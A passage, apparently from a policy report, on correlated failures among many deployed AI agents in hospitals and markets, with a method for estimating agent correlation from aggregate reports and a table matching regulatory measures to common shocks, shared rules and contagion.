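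Tests of rare events need many runs. If 300 simulated crises produce no joint withdrawal, the true rate could still be about 1%. A regulator could supplement simulations by monitoring real agents. Suppose hospitals each report how far their agent's deferrals are from normal, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Kohli points out that the regulator can then estimate the average correlation r between agents from the total alone, using the same sum of variances and covariances as in the ten-firm example. For 1,000 hospitals, the square of the total averages 1,000 if the agents are independent and about 101,000 if r is only 0.1. Existing encryption methods can add up the reports without revealing any of them.

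Monitoring what agents do also seems to work better than counting their providers. Across 240 simulated markets, an index based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses, while provider concentration explained none. But a correlation averaged over calm months can miss rare joint exits, so a regulator should also record the largest number of agents that stopped in any one hour.

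### Matching the measure to the cause

If forty hospitals each switch to a different model but keep the same default threshold, they gain protection against a faulty model but little against an unfamiliar illness. The table lists the links between agents that each measure could weaken.

| Measure | Common shock | Common rule | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep quoting | Helps until losses or exemptions release the firms | Can delay exits, but the exemptions are themselves shared | Helps, because bids that stay slow the fall |
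| Ride-through rule | Helps within the range it covers | Replaces a needlessly cautious setting | Helps by preventing the first exits |
| More model providers | Helps if the fault lies with one provider | Helps only if the rule comes from the model | May help or harm, depending on spare capacity |
| Varied thresholds | Helps in moderate shocks | The most direct remedy | Helps if the gaps are wide enough |
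| Slower exit | Buys time | Softens the effect | Helps most when each exit triggers others |
| Spare capacity | Helps if the backup avoids the same shock | Helps if the backup follows a different rule | Helps unless the backup becomes overloaded |
| Tests of many agents | Show which shocks stop them | Show who shares a threshold | Show it only if the agents can affect one another |
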